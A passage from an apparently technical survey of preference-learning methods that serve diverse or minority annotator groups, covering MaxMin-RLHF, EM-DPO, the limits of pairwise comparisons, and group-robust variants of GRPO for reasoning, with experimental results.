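Compared with the last column, group B gains 10 to 15 points and group A loses nothing. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from equal groups, so the column for equal groups is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, B gains 2 to 8 points and A gains 1 to 2. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points and these gains could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method can find a small minority.

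*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses the case where the worst-served group is also small, so there are few comparisons for training that group's reward model. The method uses the whole dataset to learn the values that the groups share, and each group's own comparisons to learn what is specific to that group.

### Soft assignment with one policy per group

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model, or *policy*, π without a separate reward model. It treats β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as the reward for answer y to prompt x, where π₀ is the starting model. Training adjusts π until this reward predicts the annotators' choices.

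Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine DPO with soft assignment. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with one policy per group and equal group shares η_k, then repeats three steps:

1. For each annotator i and group k, multiply η_k by the probabilities that policy k gives to all of the annotator's choices. Divide by the sum over groups to get the membership probability γ_ik.
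2. Set each η_k to the average of γ_ik over all annotators.
3. Train every policy by DPO on everyone's comparisons, giving those of annotator i the weight γ_ik in policy k.

A second stage combines the policies into one by minimising the largest *regret*, the reward a group loses by getting the shared policy instead of its own. Suppose one user values three answers at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Maximising the lowest reward selects the third answer, which raises the first user's reward from 0.01 to 0.02 but lowers the second user's from 10 to 1. Minimising the largest regret selects the second answer. Regret also suits comparison data, which show only differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the data, but it can change which group seems worst off. It doesn't affect regret, because regret is itself a difference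 between rewards.

In their first experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used three possible answers and 200 simulated annotators, who made ten comparisons each. The annotators belonged to three groups, which made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the total and each preferred a different answer. EM-DPO recovered these shares. Ordinary DPO gave the largest group its favourite answer and left the other two with the highest possible regret. The combined policy, which weighted the three groups' policies nearly equally, had equal regret for all three groups.

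Equal treatment left the majority much worse off here. If each policy produces its own group's favourite answer, the largest group now gets its favourite about a third of the time instead of nearly always. The share of annotators who get their favourite falls from about 54% to 33% on average.

### Groups that comparisons cannot reveal

Two groups with opposite preferences can cancel each other out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators give three answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse these scores. Every pair of answers then splits the annotators evenly, as it would if they were all indifferent. If each annotator instead picks the best of the three, the answer scored 0 gets only 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if they were all indifferent.

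In a 2026 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify hidden preferences from limited data per annotator, however many annotators there are, but that rankings of three or more answers are. *MoPLEx* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments with artificial annotators and a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. With three or four groups and pairwise comparisons, EM assigned annotators to groups barely better than chance.

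Developers also need to record which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about annotators, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably learn how much their preferences vary.

Chidambaram and colleagues later applied EM-DPO to Mistral 7B, again with simulated users. One dataset represented four countries, with 15% of users from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user answered 32 survey questions by drawing from their country's real distribution of answers. The simulated countries differ realistically, but there are no consistent minorities within them, because a user's answer to one question doesn't affect the next. The researchers chose the number of groups using validation data from each true group, which a developer wouldn't have if the groups were hidden.

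Simulated annotators may be least reliable for the groups that most need protection. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) concludes that language models can substitute well for annotators from large, varied groups, but human annotators are preferable when a group is cohesive and the model has little information about it or relies on stereotypes.

Some work looks for hidden groups among real people. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses hard EM to assign each user in emotional-support conversations to whichever of two language models better predicts their dialogues. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clusters annotators who label texts as sexist or not. Its English-language annotators formed groups of 75, 224 and 49, which answered "yes" for 22%, 44% and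 64% of texts, respectively. These groups differ in how they label texts, though, not in which answers they want from a language model.

### When averaging may be the right aim

Maximising the lowest reward gives the most influence to the worst-served group, regardless of its size or preferences. This is a poor rule for factual questions or computer code, where a minority may prefer wrong answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and treats departures from that preference as annotator error. A group that makes unusual choices could therefore gain influence under MaxMin-RLHF but lose it under this method. Choosing between the two methods requires judging whether the disagreement is about taste or correctness.

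Even when tastes differ, a developer may reasonably aim for the highest average benefit, for example when choosing a default writing style that users can easily change. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) targets the population's mean utility. A single reward model does not always achieve the highest average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 20% prefer B by 5. B is better on average, by 0.2 units, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose A in 59% of comparisons. *MixDPO* (2026) therefore models the strength of preferences as a distribution, without dividing people into groups. Averaging rewards assumes that one unit means the same for everyone.

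Another objection is that the groups themselves may be unstable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that people's preferences change and that clusters of annotators can be too small or too large. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no method that learns from annotators' feedback, including grouping, can restore opinions they never expressed.

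### Difficulty groups in training for reasoning

Language models also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), where "group" means several attempts at one prompt. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and one of four attempts is right, that attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

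Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that normalisation of this kind also favours dominant preferences over minority ones when rewards reflect personal taste. They instead compare each reward with past rewards from the same preference group.

In reasoning, the groups can be sets of prompts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, form them from the model's current success rate:

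1. Record whether at least one of eight attempts at a prompt is correct, and average this over recent visits to the prompt.
2. Put the prompt in one of ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A prompt changes bins only if it crosses a boundary by a set margin.
3. Keep a running average S of the training loss in each bin.
4. Multiply the advantages of the bin's prompts by exp(0.65 · S), up to a maximum of 15.

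This is hard assignment based on the model's own errors, much like an error set that is continually updated, so group membership changes as the model learns. Late in training, about 45% of prompts were still in the lowest bin for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that bin was almost empty and most prompts were in the top two bins.

The method is meant to give hard bins more weight, but early in training it gave more weight to prompts the model could already solve some of the time. This is probably useful, since a larger weight has no effect when the advantages are zero. The loss in step 3 is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Before the model changes, the advantages for each prompt average to zero, so hard and easy prompts can have nearly the same loss.

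A second version changes the number of attempts per prompt instead of the weights, keeping the average at four. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts. The table shows the percentage of test benchmark problems for which at least one of eight attempts was correct, at each run's best checkpoint.

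| Parameters | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average performance improved here, whereas robust training often lowers it in classification. Prompts that the model always solves have advantages of zero, so shifting training away from them does little harm.

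Success rates on these bins cannot measure worst-group performance. The lowest bin has a success rate below 10% by definition, so training can only move prompts out of it. A lasting weakness in one area, such as geometry, may also be spread over several bins, where the method cannot single it out. In a separate small test on the MATH benchmark, Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. They trained only on mathematics and did not systematically test whether the gains hold on other kinds of data.
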